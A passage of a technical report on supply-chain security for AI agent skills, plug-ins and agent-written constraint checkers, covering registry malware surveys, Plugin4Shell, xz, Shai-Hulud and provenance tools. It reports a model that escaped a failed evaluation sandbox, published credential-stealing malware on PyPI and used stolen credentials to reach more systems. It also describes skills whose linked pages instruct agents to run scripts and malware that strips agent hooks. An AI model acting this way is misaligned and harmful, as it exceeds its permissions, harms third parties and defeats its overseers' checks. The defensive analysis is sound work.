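A skill in these registries is a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes a few scripts. Claude Code introduced the format in October 2025, and other coding agents adopted it. By January 2026, the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied listed 98,380 skills from 11,246 GitHub repositories. Both mainly indexed skills from GitHub, and neither vetted them.

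Red Hat identifies three weaknesses in the way developers share plug-ins. Nothing runs in a sandbox, so every component has all the user's permissions. An update may install whatever is newest in the repository, with no fixed version and no digest to check it against. Components also call one another, so a person who agrees to one installation may run a chain of scripts without approving any of them individually.

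Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the instruction files and only 8.5% in executable code, so the field evidence applies more to written instructions than to programs.

### Why the measured rates differ

Liu and colleagues searched all 98,380 skills in their collection for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords, and found 4,287 with at least one. They ran each of these in an isolated container for up to 60 seconds at a time, and 762 showed warning signs. Two researchers reviewed those separately and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries removed all 157.

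Other surveys used different samples and definitions. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a detector to about 150,000 skills in seven registries, and its researchers confirmed 400 of the 620 flagged skills as malicious. The security company ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk (2026), another security company, studied 3,984.

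| Survey | What it counted | Number | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill | 157 | 0.16% |
| Liu and colleagues | At least one suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| *MalSkills* | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 400 | about 0.27% |
| ESET | Directly malicious | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |
| ESET | Suspicious | about 25,000 | about 2.8% |
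| Snyk | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Snyk | At least one critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| Snyk | Any security issue | 1,467 | 36.8% |

The counts vary mostly because they use different definitions. A skill with a password carelessly left in its script has a security issue, but it is not malicious. Snyk's headline blurs this distinction by describing the 1,467 skills as "malicious payloads", although the company confirmed only 76.

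Sampling matters too, because a single attacker can publish hundreds of near-identical skills. One actor was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%) in Liu and colleagues' study. Without that actor, the rate would have been 0.07%. *MalSkillBench* (2026) similarly found that 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, came mostly from a few large campaigns. Snyk's rate may be higher partly because it published its study in early February 2026, the same week that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills.

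A later post, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), draws on 35,878 skills submitted for analysis. People often submit files they already distrust, so the share of malicious skills in this collection may not match the share in any registry. In *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security firm Acronis found more than 575 malicious skills, but this count is even less informative because it comes without a total. ClawHub's maintainers avoid these problems in *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, which gives scan results for 67,453 skills but does not try to estimate how many are malicious.

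The 0.16% figure is a lower bound, and the true rate could be much higher. Liu and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious. They classed 1.9% of these as missed attacks, which implies about 78 among all the unconfirmed skills and raises the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the short test. A dormant trigger may be a backdoor or an ordinary feature that needs particular settings. If all the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%.

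A user's chance of having installed a malicious skill depends on which skills people choose, so none of these rates measures it. A few popular malicious skills could do more damage than thousands that nobody installs. Snyk tells anyone who installed a skill in the past month that there is a 13% chance it has a critical flaw, but that would be true only if people chose skills at random.

A registry's own checks reduce the risk but do not remove it. *MalSkills* found 262 of its 400 confirmed cases in three registries that advertise security checks.

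### Clones that turned malicious later

In August 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs reported a malicious campaign on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills and gave the copies names that were easy to mistake for the originals. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out.

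Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installs of one family of these skills. The same person can account for many installs, and Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies already on users' machines stayed there until the users deleted them.

Version pinning would have protected many early users. A pinned installation stays at one exact version, so the harmful update would have reached them only if they chose to accept it. Pinning would not have helped anyone who first installed a clone after the change, and those users needed to review the code or check who had published it. The download count was misleading because it came from downloads made while the skill was harmless. A publisher could build trust in a cloned checker the same way, by keeping it correct for months before deleting one condition.

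In November, AIR, another security firm, reported a similar campaign that it calls TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular coding skills that were supposedly improved but installed a password stealer on Windows. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), each copy included a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded the attacker's file. The signature was valid but covered only the updater. A checker's signature would likewise have to cover every file that the checker loads.

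AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malicious files on 26 November, although the original account had disappeared. Of these, 413 were forks, copies of a whole repository under another account. Nothing in a fork alerts its owner when the original turns out to be harmful. Another 20 repositories belonged to real developers and had received the files through a stolen access token. One malicious skill was also still on skills.sh. Zahn notes in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that it had passed three security scans there.

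### A skill whose linked page changed

A skill can also become harmful without any change to its own files. AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill advertised for designing a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill referred agents to installation documentation at an address that looked official but belonged to AIR. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

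AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that nobody has independently confirmed this figure and that AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The evidence for the method is better. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and read the file, which was still available in September. He found a wrong address in it but no malicious line. The maintainers of a collection with around 36,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, had accepted the skill after a few days. The skill then appeared as popular as the whole collection.

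Pinning the skill would not have helped, because its files, and therefore their digest, never changed. The scanners AIR tried also cleared it, because they examined only the submitted files. One fix is to include the installation instructions in the package, so a reviewer sees them and a digest covers them. Another is to let agents download code only from approved addresses. A team should apply the same rule to a checker that loads its list of blocked accounts from a web page.

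Hoppe concludes that the best protection is to write one's own skills. This works less well if an agent writes them, because the EvoMal experiments by Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed that agents can copy malicious code from the skills they read.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning helps only if the agent enforces it. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that four widely used coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, did not enforce it. The disclosure concerns plug-ins that a marketplace has reviewed and pinned to one commit, which is a saved version of the code. A commit's identifier is computed from its contents, so it serves as a digest.

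Let *x* be the reviewed code and *d* = *h*(*x*) its digest. When an agent downloads some code *y*, it should run it only if

*h*(*y*) = *d*

The four agents asked for version *d* but never checked that the code they received was that version. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could therefore supply different code, and the installation would still look pinned. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, notes that users did not have to click anything for the swap to happen. Claude Code and Codex updated plug-ins automatically by default, so even a plug-in that had been harmless for months could change.

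To fix the flaw, the agent itself has to make the missing comparison before running anything, because what it finally installs can't be checked from the marketplace. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarizes the companies' responses. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity. The claim that the flaw affected millions of agents is AIR's own estimate, and AIR sells products that it says protected customers.

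Plugin4Shell is the registry case most directly relevant to constraints. The pin is itself a constraint because it determines which code an agent may run. When it failed, it allowed code it should have blocked and left a reassuring record. The flaw appeared in products from four companies, so checkers written by different teams can evidently share a mistake.

A correct comparison ensures that agents run the reviewed version of a plug-in, but it would not have stopped every attack, because reviewers may not have understood the code they reviewed. It does protect against a change of ownership. AIR separately reported that 925 skills already in use were taken over through their repositories, which by its count affected 134,000 agents. Agents that stayed on an earlier verified version would not have received the new owner's code.

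### SolarWinds and the build process

Digests and signatures are computed from finished software, so they offer no protection if an attacker alters the software before the publisher signs it. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye discovered a backdoor in Orion, a network management product from the US company SolarWinds. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had entered the system that built Orion. When a build started, their malware replaced one source file while the compiler was running, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a normal update, which the company estimated fewer than 18,000 customers installed.

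Reviewing the stored source would not have revealed the attack, because that source was clean. Checking the signature would only have confirmed that the update came from SolarWinds. If identical source always produced identical files, comparing the update with a second build from a separate system could have exposed the attack by showing a difference, as in Wheeler's test for compilers.

A team often packages a Python checker with other files before agents receive it, even if the checker needs no compiler. An attacker who controls the packaging step can replace the checker after a reviewer has approved it. The team can detect this by comparing the packaged file with the approved version.

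A more recent attack also compromised the publisher. In September 2026, malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for agents, appeared on npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reported that they contained a program that stole developers' credentials. According to ClawBeat's summary (2026), the attackers obtained MemTensor's publishing tokens through its automated release system. One package was a plug-in for OpenClaw, and its harmful code could run whenever an agent recalled a memory. Installing software only from MemTensor's genuine accounts would not have protected users.

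### xz and the trusted maintainer

The attacker in the xz case published the software itself. The xz project provides a compression library that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for more than two years and became a maintainer with the power to issue releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key run commands on certain servers through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor on 28 March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second longer. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, not the stable versions that most servers run.

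Signatures and accurate provenance would not have stopped this attack, because the record would have correctly listed an authorised maintainer. Ordinary tests would have missed it too, since nobody running them had the secret key.

Part of the attack was in a build script that appeared in the release archives but not in the public repository, so Linux distributors who built the library directly from the repository would not have activated this backdoor. But a maintainer could have put the script in the repository too. A more general defence is to require a second person to approve each release without relying on the author's explanation. The project was short of people to do this because it had relied on a single volunteer for years.

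An agent that has written many sound checkers may gain similar trust. Its record is useful evidence about how likely it is to make honest mistakes in similar work, but little evidence about whether a checker is safe if the agent wrote it after reading a malicious example or for someone who had taken over its account.

### Shai-Hulud and automatic spread

In September 2025, a program called Shai-Hulud spread itself through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the program ran and searched the computer for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to other packages the token gave it access to and released new versions of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages.

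The infected versions came from the real maintainers' accounts, so checking the publisher's identity would not have stopped them. Requiring the maintainer to approve each release on a separate device would have stopped the spread, because a stolen token alone could not publish anything. In EvoMal's branching model, this would bring the number of new infections caused by each existing one close to zero. GitHub, which owns npm, responded by planning shorter-lived tokens and stricter authentication for publishing. Users could also have protected themselves by waiting a few days before installing any new version, which would have given others time to notice the infection.

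Later versions of Shai-Hulud have reached coding agents. Trent describes an intrusion, reported by the security firm Mandiant in September 2026, in which an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a malicious Python package, and after the package was installed, the developer's company lost access tokens and source code. The attacker then released Shai-Hulud, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories and into a package the company published.

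Related malware also adds commands to Claude Code's settings so that the malware runs again at the start of each session. Uninstalling the infected package leaves these commands in place. The same settings can hold permission rules and hooks that block actions, so malware that can edit them could also remove constraints. After such an infection, an operator should delete the package and compare the settings with an approved copy.

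An agent can publish malicious code even when no attacker is involved. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had done so during a cybersecurity evaluation whose isolation had failed. Trent recounts that the model found instructions in its fictional environment that referred to a nonexistent Python package. It wrote the package, included code to steal credentials, and published it on the real PyPI after getting past the registry's email and phone checks. The model noted in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it believed it was still in a simulation.

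PyPI's defences removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to reach further systems. Verifying the publisher's phone number did not prevent the attack. A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have protected all 15 systems.

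## Provenance and attestation for code that an agent wrote

Accurate provenance would not have stopped the xz attack, and in Plugin4Shell the digests gave no protection because the agents never checked them. Teams that share constraint code will probably rely on the same kinds of records, so it matters what each one establishes and who checks it. The tools and proposals are for software in general, and none of their developers tested them on constraint code.

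### in-toto statements

in-toto is an open-source framework for signed claims about how people and machines produced a piece of software. Its basic unit is the statement, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines as a small structured file with four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the statement format.
- `subject` lists the artifacts that the claim is about, each with its digest.
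- `predicateType` is an address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a test result.
- `predicate` contains the claim itself.

The signer signs the whole statement. A verifier checks the signature, computes the digest of the received file and compares it with the subject. If both checks pass, the verifier knows that the holder of a certain key made this claim about exactly these bytes. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that the claim may still be false or incomplete. If a signed statement reports that a checker passed 10,000 tests, the verifier has to trust the signer or run the tests again.

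in-toto matches subjects by digest alone, so a file's name has no effect on the result. This leaves room for a substitution. Suppose a company has signed separate refund checkers for its yen and dollar shops. An attacker who puts the yen checker where the harness expects the dollar one hasn't altered any bytes, and both the digest and the signature are valid. The verifier also has to compare the intended use in the predicate with the actual use.

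### Sigstore

Traditional signing depends on a secret key that the publisher keeps for years, and anyone who copies the key can sign in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the long-lived key. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, summarises how it works:

1. The publisher, or an automated release workflow, logs in through an existing identity provider such as GitHub.
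2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a short-lived certificate for that identity.
3. The publisher signs the artifact.
4. A public log called Rekor, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, records the signature.

The verifier learns which account or workflow signed the file. A stolen key is of little use once its certificate has expired, and publishers can search the log for signatures they did not make. However, an attacker who controls the release workflow can obtain a genuine certificate, and a malicious maintainer, like the one in the xz case, already has the access needed to sign.

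A certificate can identify the agent that wrote a piece of code only if that agent has its own account. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If ten agents share an account, the signature on a checker doesn't identify which of them wrote it.

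### SLSA levels

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard that grades how well an organisation protects its software from tampering. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has one set of levels for building software and another for managing source code (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | Main requirement | What it adds for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the platform built the package | Helps catch mistakes, but is easy to forge |
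| Build 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps its signing key away from the code they run | Makes tampering during the build much harder |
| Source 1 | Version control | Identifies each version exactly |
| Source 2 | A permanent history with a record of each change | Shows who changed what, and when |
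| Source 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on protected code | Shows which rules applied to a version |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Makes it harder for one insider to add malicious code |

Build 3's requirement to keep the signing key away from the build carries over to agents. If an agent can use the key that signs checkers, a prompt injection could lead it to sign a bad checker. The key should belong to a separate service that the agent can't command.

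SLSA levels do not measure code quality or protect against a malicious producer, so a checker could meet the highest level in both tracks and still approve every payment. A package's level also does not extend to its dependencies.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program, usually in SPDX or CycloneDX format. When a library turns out to be vulnerable, an operator can search these inventories to find the programs that contain it. Newer versions of both formats can also list AI models and datasets.

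An ordinary inventory of a short checker that imports nothing would be almost empty, and so of little use. The components that matter are those that influenced the agent that wrote it, such as the model and the examples it read. Koch (2026) notes in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* that even a list of these does not show that the checker meets its requirements. Koch also describes a Google tool, k8s-aibom, that labels each entry in an AI inventory as declared, inferred or unresolved. These labels help because a developer's description of which model a system uses is weaker evidence than an observation of the running system.

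### What to record when the author is an agent

SLSA defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed, and it does not trace provenance any further back. That is sensible when a colleague wrote the code, because a reviewer can ask what the colleague meant, but after an agent's session ends there is nobody to ask. This gap affects a great deal of software. Kainan and Hershman quote Google's chief executive, who wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it.

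A checker that an agent wrote and nobody reviewed is therefore not source in SLSA's sense. It is closer to the output of a build, which SLSA defines as a process that turns some artifacts into others. The provenance record should then list what went into the session:

- *The model and harness.* Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered. The two can differ when a general name, such as "latest", leads to a particular version.
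- *The prompt*, including standing instructions. A bad instruction can put the same flaw into every later version.
- *The retrieved examples*, because agents copy flaws from code they read.
- *The records learned from*, such as game logs, past attacks or support tickets, with the source of each.
- *The test environment*, meaning the tools, data and permissions with which the checker passed its tests.
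- *Human approval*, with the name of the person and the digest of the version they saw.

The TODO Group (2026), a network of corporate open-source offices, described a demonstration that records much of this with in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. Its workflow requires a set number of human approvals, so an agent can't merge its own code. The agent's standing instructions are in a file with its own version history. The signed records stay attached to the code, so a team can verify them after moving the code to another hosting service.

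A complete list of inputs shows what the agent read, but not which inputs influenced the code. If the agent writes the list, a poisoned page can make the agent leave that page out, so the harness or a separate program should record each input as the agent receives it.

### Repeating the tests instead of the generation

With ordinary software, a verifier can sometimes check the record by comparing the program with a second, independent build. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) lists common reasons why builds differ without tampering, such as embedded timestamps, file paths and steps that finish in a varying order. Developers can remove these causes with enough work, and programs that differ for these reasons usually behave the same way.

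A language model's output varies for a different reason. The model normally picks each word partly at random. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential for an agent cannot guarantee what the agent will do, since identical weights and inputs can give different outputs. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone wants to repeat the session. If *x* stands for the recorded inputs and *r* for the random choices and everything else that nobody recorded, the checker is

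C = G(*x*, *r*)

A verifier who has only *x* can't reproduce C, and a different result is not a sign of tampering.

Although the generation is random, the finished checker normally isn't. It is a small program that gives the same answer each time it receives the same state and action. For a fixed list of *n* test cases, anyone who has the file can recompute all the answers:

C(*s*₁, *a*₁), C(*s*₂, *a*₂), …, C(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

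If repeating the tests gives answers that differ from the signed ones, either the report was false or the checker depends on something outside its inputs, such as the date or a remote file. Either is a good reason to reject the checker. Repeating the tests takes little compute because it needs no language model.

Rerunning tests is not an exact substitute for rebuilding the file. A successful rebuild links the file to its source, while repeated tests show only how the file behaves on *n* cases. For a constraint, behaviour matters more than the link to source. But rerunning the author's own tests repeats any errors in the expected answers, such as those from a poisoned log. A verifier gets much better evidence by adding new cases whose answers come from an independent source, such as the official rules of a game.

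### An attestation for one checker

Breakthrough, one of the games in *AutoHarness*, illustrates how these records would work. Players move their pieces one square forward, straight or diagonally, but may capture only diagonally. Suppose an agent wrote `is_legal_action()` for the standard 8×8 board. An in-toto statement about this function could contain the following invented entries.

| Field | Entry |
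|---|---|
| Subject | `is_legal_action.py`, digest `4e9b…` |
| Predicate type | Agent-written constraint, version 1 |
| Harness and model | Harness 3.1; requested model "latest"; answering model dated 2 October 2026 |
| Prompt | Digest of the full instructions |
| Retrieved examples | Digests of two checkers for other board games |
| Records learned from | Digests of 40 game logs, with the server that produced each |
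| Environment | Breakthrough, 8 × 8 board, game server version 2.3 |
| Listed assumptions | Two players; the top row of the board comes first in the text |
| Tests | Digests of the test cases and of the software that ran them; 5,000 legal and 5,000 illegal moves; no errors |
| Approval | Named reviewer; digest `4e9b…`; this environment only; expires 1 June 2027 |

The team's admission service signs the statement with a key that the agent can't access. The test entry counts legal and illegal moves separately because a checker that rejects every move would make no errors on the illegal ones. With 5,000 cases of each kind, the bound on each error rate is about 6 in 10,000, assuming the cases are independent.

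Suppose an attacker changes the file by deleting the condition that captures must be diagonal. The file's digest is no longer `4e9b…`, so it doesn't match the subject. If the attacker also writes the new digest into the statement, the statement's signature is no longer valid. As with a pinned plug-in, the harness has to compare the digests before it runs the file.

Suppose an attacker controlled one of the game servers and made it report straight captures as legal. The agent would learn to allow them, and the tests would miss the error because their cases came from the same server. Every digest and signature would be valid when the service signed the statement, so nothing would look wrong. Once someone discovered the attack, the team could search its attestations for the server's name to find every checker that learned from those logs. It could then search the retrieved examples for the digests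 of those checkers to find code whose author read one of them. Without attestation entries for source logs and retrieved examples, the team would have to re-examine its whole library.

Later, another team wants to use the checker on a six-by-six board. The team's harness reads the board size from the game, compares it with the environment entry and will not load the checker until it passes new tests. A change in the server version is a less precise warning. If version 2.4 introduces a rule that nobody listed as an assumption, the new version number will still prompt a retest, though many of these retests will find nothing wrong.

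Some threats would pass every one of these comparisons:

- The agent wrote a backdoor in the first place, and the tests did not trigger it. The statement then describes the backdoored file correctly.
- The records were accurate but one-sided, and the agent drew too broad a rule from them.
- The program that collects the inputs missed a page that the agent had read.
- The reviewer approved a mistake, or an attacker persuaded the service to sign, which is also the weak point of the signed quarantine for skills.
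- The harness loads the right checker and ignores its answer. The statement covers the file, not the code that calls it.

### Four proposals

Four designs from 2026 extend the existing tools, each at a different stage between writing code and using it.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, describe a design that records provenance from the time the agent writes the code. A program attached to the agent's harness stores a log of each session. When someone commits the code, the program signs an in-toto statement that has the commit as its subject and lists the digest of every log. Before release, a gate checks the signature, confirms that the statement belongs to this commit and compares each log with its digest. It blocks the release if anything is missing. However, GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped", so a badly configured gate could let unverified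 code through.

The logs and the signing key have to be out of the agent's reach. The format Kainan and Hershman published requires the harness's name and version and an accountable owner, but the model, the tools, the context the agent read and the human reviewers are optional in the general format. A team that shares constraint code should make these optional fields compulsory. Kainan and Hershman do not report the system in operation.

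Koch is concerned with the decision to release. His Assurance Spine is a set of rules for when a piece of evidence may count. Suppose a claim *c* needs a set of properties R(*c*) before a team may rely on it. Each piece of passing evidence *e* reports some properties P(*e*), and its source is qualified to establish only the properties in S(*e*). The evidence is sufficient if

R(*c*) ⊆ ⋃ₑ (P(*e*) ∩ S(*e*))

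where the union covers all passing evidence for the claim. For the Breakthrough checker, R(*c*) might be "tested on illegal moves", "tested on legal moves" and "approved by a person". A test program can supply the first two. If it also reports human approval, the rules reject that evidence, because a test program isn't qualified to establish approval. One failed test also blocks the claim, however many others passed. Similarly, a review by a second language model never counts as approval by someone with authority.

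Koch's rules also cover stale evidence. Each item of evidence lists the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new tool, model, policy or dataset. A team may reuse the evidence only if it knows that none of these has changed. If it can't tell, it has to test more widely. A reference implementation encodes the rules and passes its own contract tests. A field study and trials with real coding agents are still only planned.

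Kettle protects the build. It runs each build in a fresh virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the computer's owner can't read or alter the work through software. The process has four main steps:

1. The processor computes a digest of all the software that starts in the virtual machine, including Kettle.
2. Kettle fetches the source and its dependencies, checks their digests and runs the build.
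3. It writes a SLSA record of the inputs and outputs as an in-toto statement.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the digest from step 1 and a digest of the record.

A verifier checks the processor maker's signature and compares the digests, without repeating the build. This would address an attack like the one on SolarWinds. The verifier has to trust AMD or Intel instead of the company that runs the build machines, and the design doesn't cover an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. Arko and Asad summarise the remaining limit as "Attestation proves identity, not intent." They have released Kettle as open-source software, but their paper contains no measurements of its speed or resistance to attack.

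For a checker in plain Python, the build might just copy a few files, so Kettle would protect only a short step. The same idea could in principle cover the agent's session. But if the model runs on a provider's servers, the protected machine can record only what the provider sent back, not which model produced it. Otsuka and colleagues note that model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, don't solve this problem because they don't cryptographically guarantee that the model in use matches the description.

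McCann's system addresses how packages are distributed. Many companies run a private registry alongside the public ones. An attacker can publish a package on a public registry with the same name as a private package and a higher version number, and the installer may install the attacker's version. A Sigstore signature doesn't show which registry supplied a file. In McCann's system, the publisher signs the package, the registry checks it and adds a second signature, and the user's installer accepts certain names only from a registry whose key it already has. A company could use this to ensure that its agents get payment checkers only from its own library.

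In McCann's implementation, verifying a small package took about one to two milliseconds, and the whole cycle of building, signing and verifying took a median of 4.51 milliseconds. He assessed the system's security by argument and did not test it with attacks. His proof that the attack can't succeed assumes that nobody steals the registry's key, and the design has no way yet to revoke a stolen one. He leaves recording which model wrote a package, and whether a person reviewed it, to future work.

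| Proposal | What it links | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kainan and Hershman | A commit and the agent sessions behind it | Published format; no reported use |
| Koch | Evidence and the decision to release | Reference code with contract tests; field trials planned |
| Arko and Asad | A finished package and its source | Working open-source software; no published measurements |
| McCann | A package and the registry that supplied it | Working implementation; speed measured |

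The two working systems protect code after someone has written it. The problems specific to agent-written constraints, such as poisoned records and stale assumptions, arise before that protection begins or after the code reaches a new deployment. The first two proposals address those problems, but nobody has yet tested either in real use.

### Signing in ordinary registries

An attestation has no effect until someone checks it, and ordinary package registries make much of the signing and checking optional. McCann compared eight package systems. npm has supported Sigstore attestations since 2023 and PyPI since 2024, but npm doesn't require publishers to use them. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has no built-in signing. NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET, has let registries add their own signature since 2019, but the installer doesn't check it by default. None of the eight requires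 both publisher and registry to sign packages and also checks the registry's identity at installation.

McCann's comparison covers what each system supports. It does not measure how many packages are signed or how many users verify the signatures, so it can't show how much protection people get.

The Go language shows that automatic checking is practical. Its tools compare each downloaded module with a public log of digests, so nobody can quietly replace a published version. The log can still include malicious modules, because the check only confirms that everyone receives the same bytes.

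Speed may be one obstacle to verifying signatures elsewhere. McCann estimates that npm's signature check adds 100 to 500 milliseconds per package, mostly because it contacts a remote log. For a project with 500 packages, that would be roughly one to four minutes if the checks ran one after another. The delay would be negligible for a harness that loads a few checkers, so constraint code is a good place to make verification compulsory.

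### Official guidance

Official guidance on agents mostly concerns their identity and operation, not the components they write. Otsuka and colleagues list a US initiative on agent standards that began in February 2026 and a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, which names five areas of work without explaining how to implement them. Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It had already published separate security guidance that covers identity spoofing and authentication.

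The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. According to Kainan and Hershman, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Providers must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The duties concern the system while it operates and do not automatically extend to the tool that wrote its code. A checker inside a hospital's high-risk system would presumably be part of that system, so the logs might include the checker's decisions, but they would not have to include the prompt or examples an agent used to write it. The Act also doesn't define a format for recording an agent's session.

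The most directly useful rule is in the highest source level of SLSA, which is an industry standard rather than a law. Two trusted people must agree to each change, and their approval holds only in one context, such as a particular branch of a repository. Code approved in one context needs a new review when someone moves it to another. For constraint code, that review is a good time to check for stale assumptions.

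The standard also lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, which could undo this protection. The exemption requires that no single person can change the robot's identity or code. This condition suits conventional automation better than agents, since a prompt injection can change what an agent writes without changing the agent's code. SLSA's examples of exempt robots include one that imports code from one repository to another. A team that used such a robot to share its checkers would skip review when the checkers enter a new environment.

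## Reviewing, proving and withdrawing inherited constraints

Before agents inherit a checker, people can review it, scanners can search it for malicious code, and a prover can sometimes show that it follows a stated rule. Once agents use it in a new deployment, the team also has to retest it and be able to withdraw it. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from ordinary code and skills, but the studies of VeriGuard and Cedar tested executable constraints written by a language model.

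### Human review

A pull request is a proposed change to a repository, which maintainers can review before they merge it. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, July 2026) examined 4,022 pull requests from coding agents such as Copilot, Devin and Claude Code. The study covered only sensitive files, such as build settings, server configuration and shell scripts. Two language models searched the added lines for security smells, which are patterns that suggest a risk without proving one. On a human-labelled sample, about 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells.

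The models flagged 38.9% of the pull requests. Most of the 8,701 smells (82.3%) concerned the supply chain, typically a dependency without a fixed version. Excessive privileges, the category closest to a faulty constraint, made up 9.6%. All the pull requests came from agents, so these rates don't show whether people would have done better.

The study's evidence on review comes from 74 genuine leaked passwords and keys, of which people had added 50 and agents 24. Only 14 drew a warning before the merge, and Sakib and colleagues list only automated tools as sources of those warnings. They count the other 60 as missed by both tools and people, but their chart labels these "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed a few without leaving a comment. A missing condition in a checker is presumably harder to spot than a password.

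Sakib and colleagues argue that agents write code faster than people can review it, but they did not measure reviewers' workload. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on how much review takes place. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code and merged it without leaving a record.

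The gap between agents and people was much smaller within the same repositories, where people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by people. But about 26% of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI assistant, compared with 2% for human-written work. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

An approval recorded under a person's name may not mean that the person reviewed anything, because agents can act through people's accounts, as they do at the fintech start-up studied in *Who Approved This?* (2026). Careful review also takes longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

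There is little evidence on whether a second reviewer helps. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), maintainers merged 81.2% of agents' pull requests when one person was involved and 80.3% when several were. The two groups handled different kinds of change, and the study did not follow the code after the merge. A team can still review constraint code more thoroughly than most code, because a deployment needs few checkers and many are short.

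Sharing the results of that effort lets more people benefit from it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes that people and agents build software from modules that human reviewers have certified. Each module would have a provenance record, a stated level of assurance and an explicit contract for how other code may use it. Some would also have formal guarantees. Microsoft's Azure Verified Modules, a curated collection for setting up cloud services, already takes this approach, though with less emphasis on security.

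Enyedi's proposal is a design, and he lists certification at scale as an open problem. A certificate for a checker would also have to state the setting it covers, as with approvals under SLSA.

### Automatic scanning

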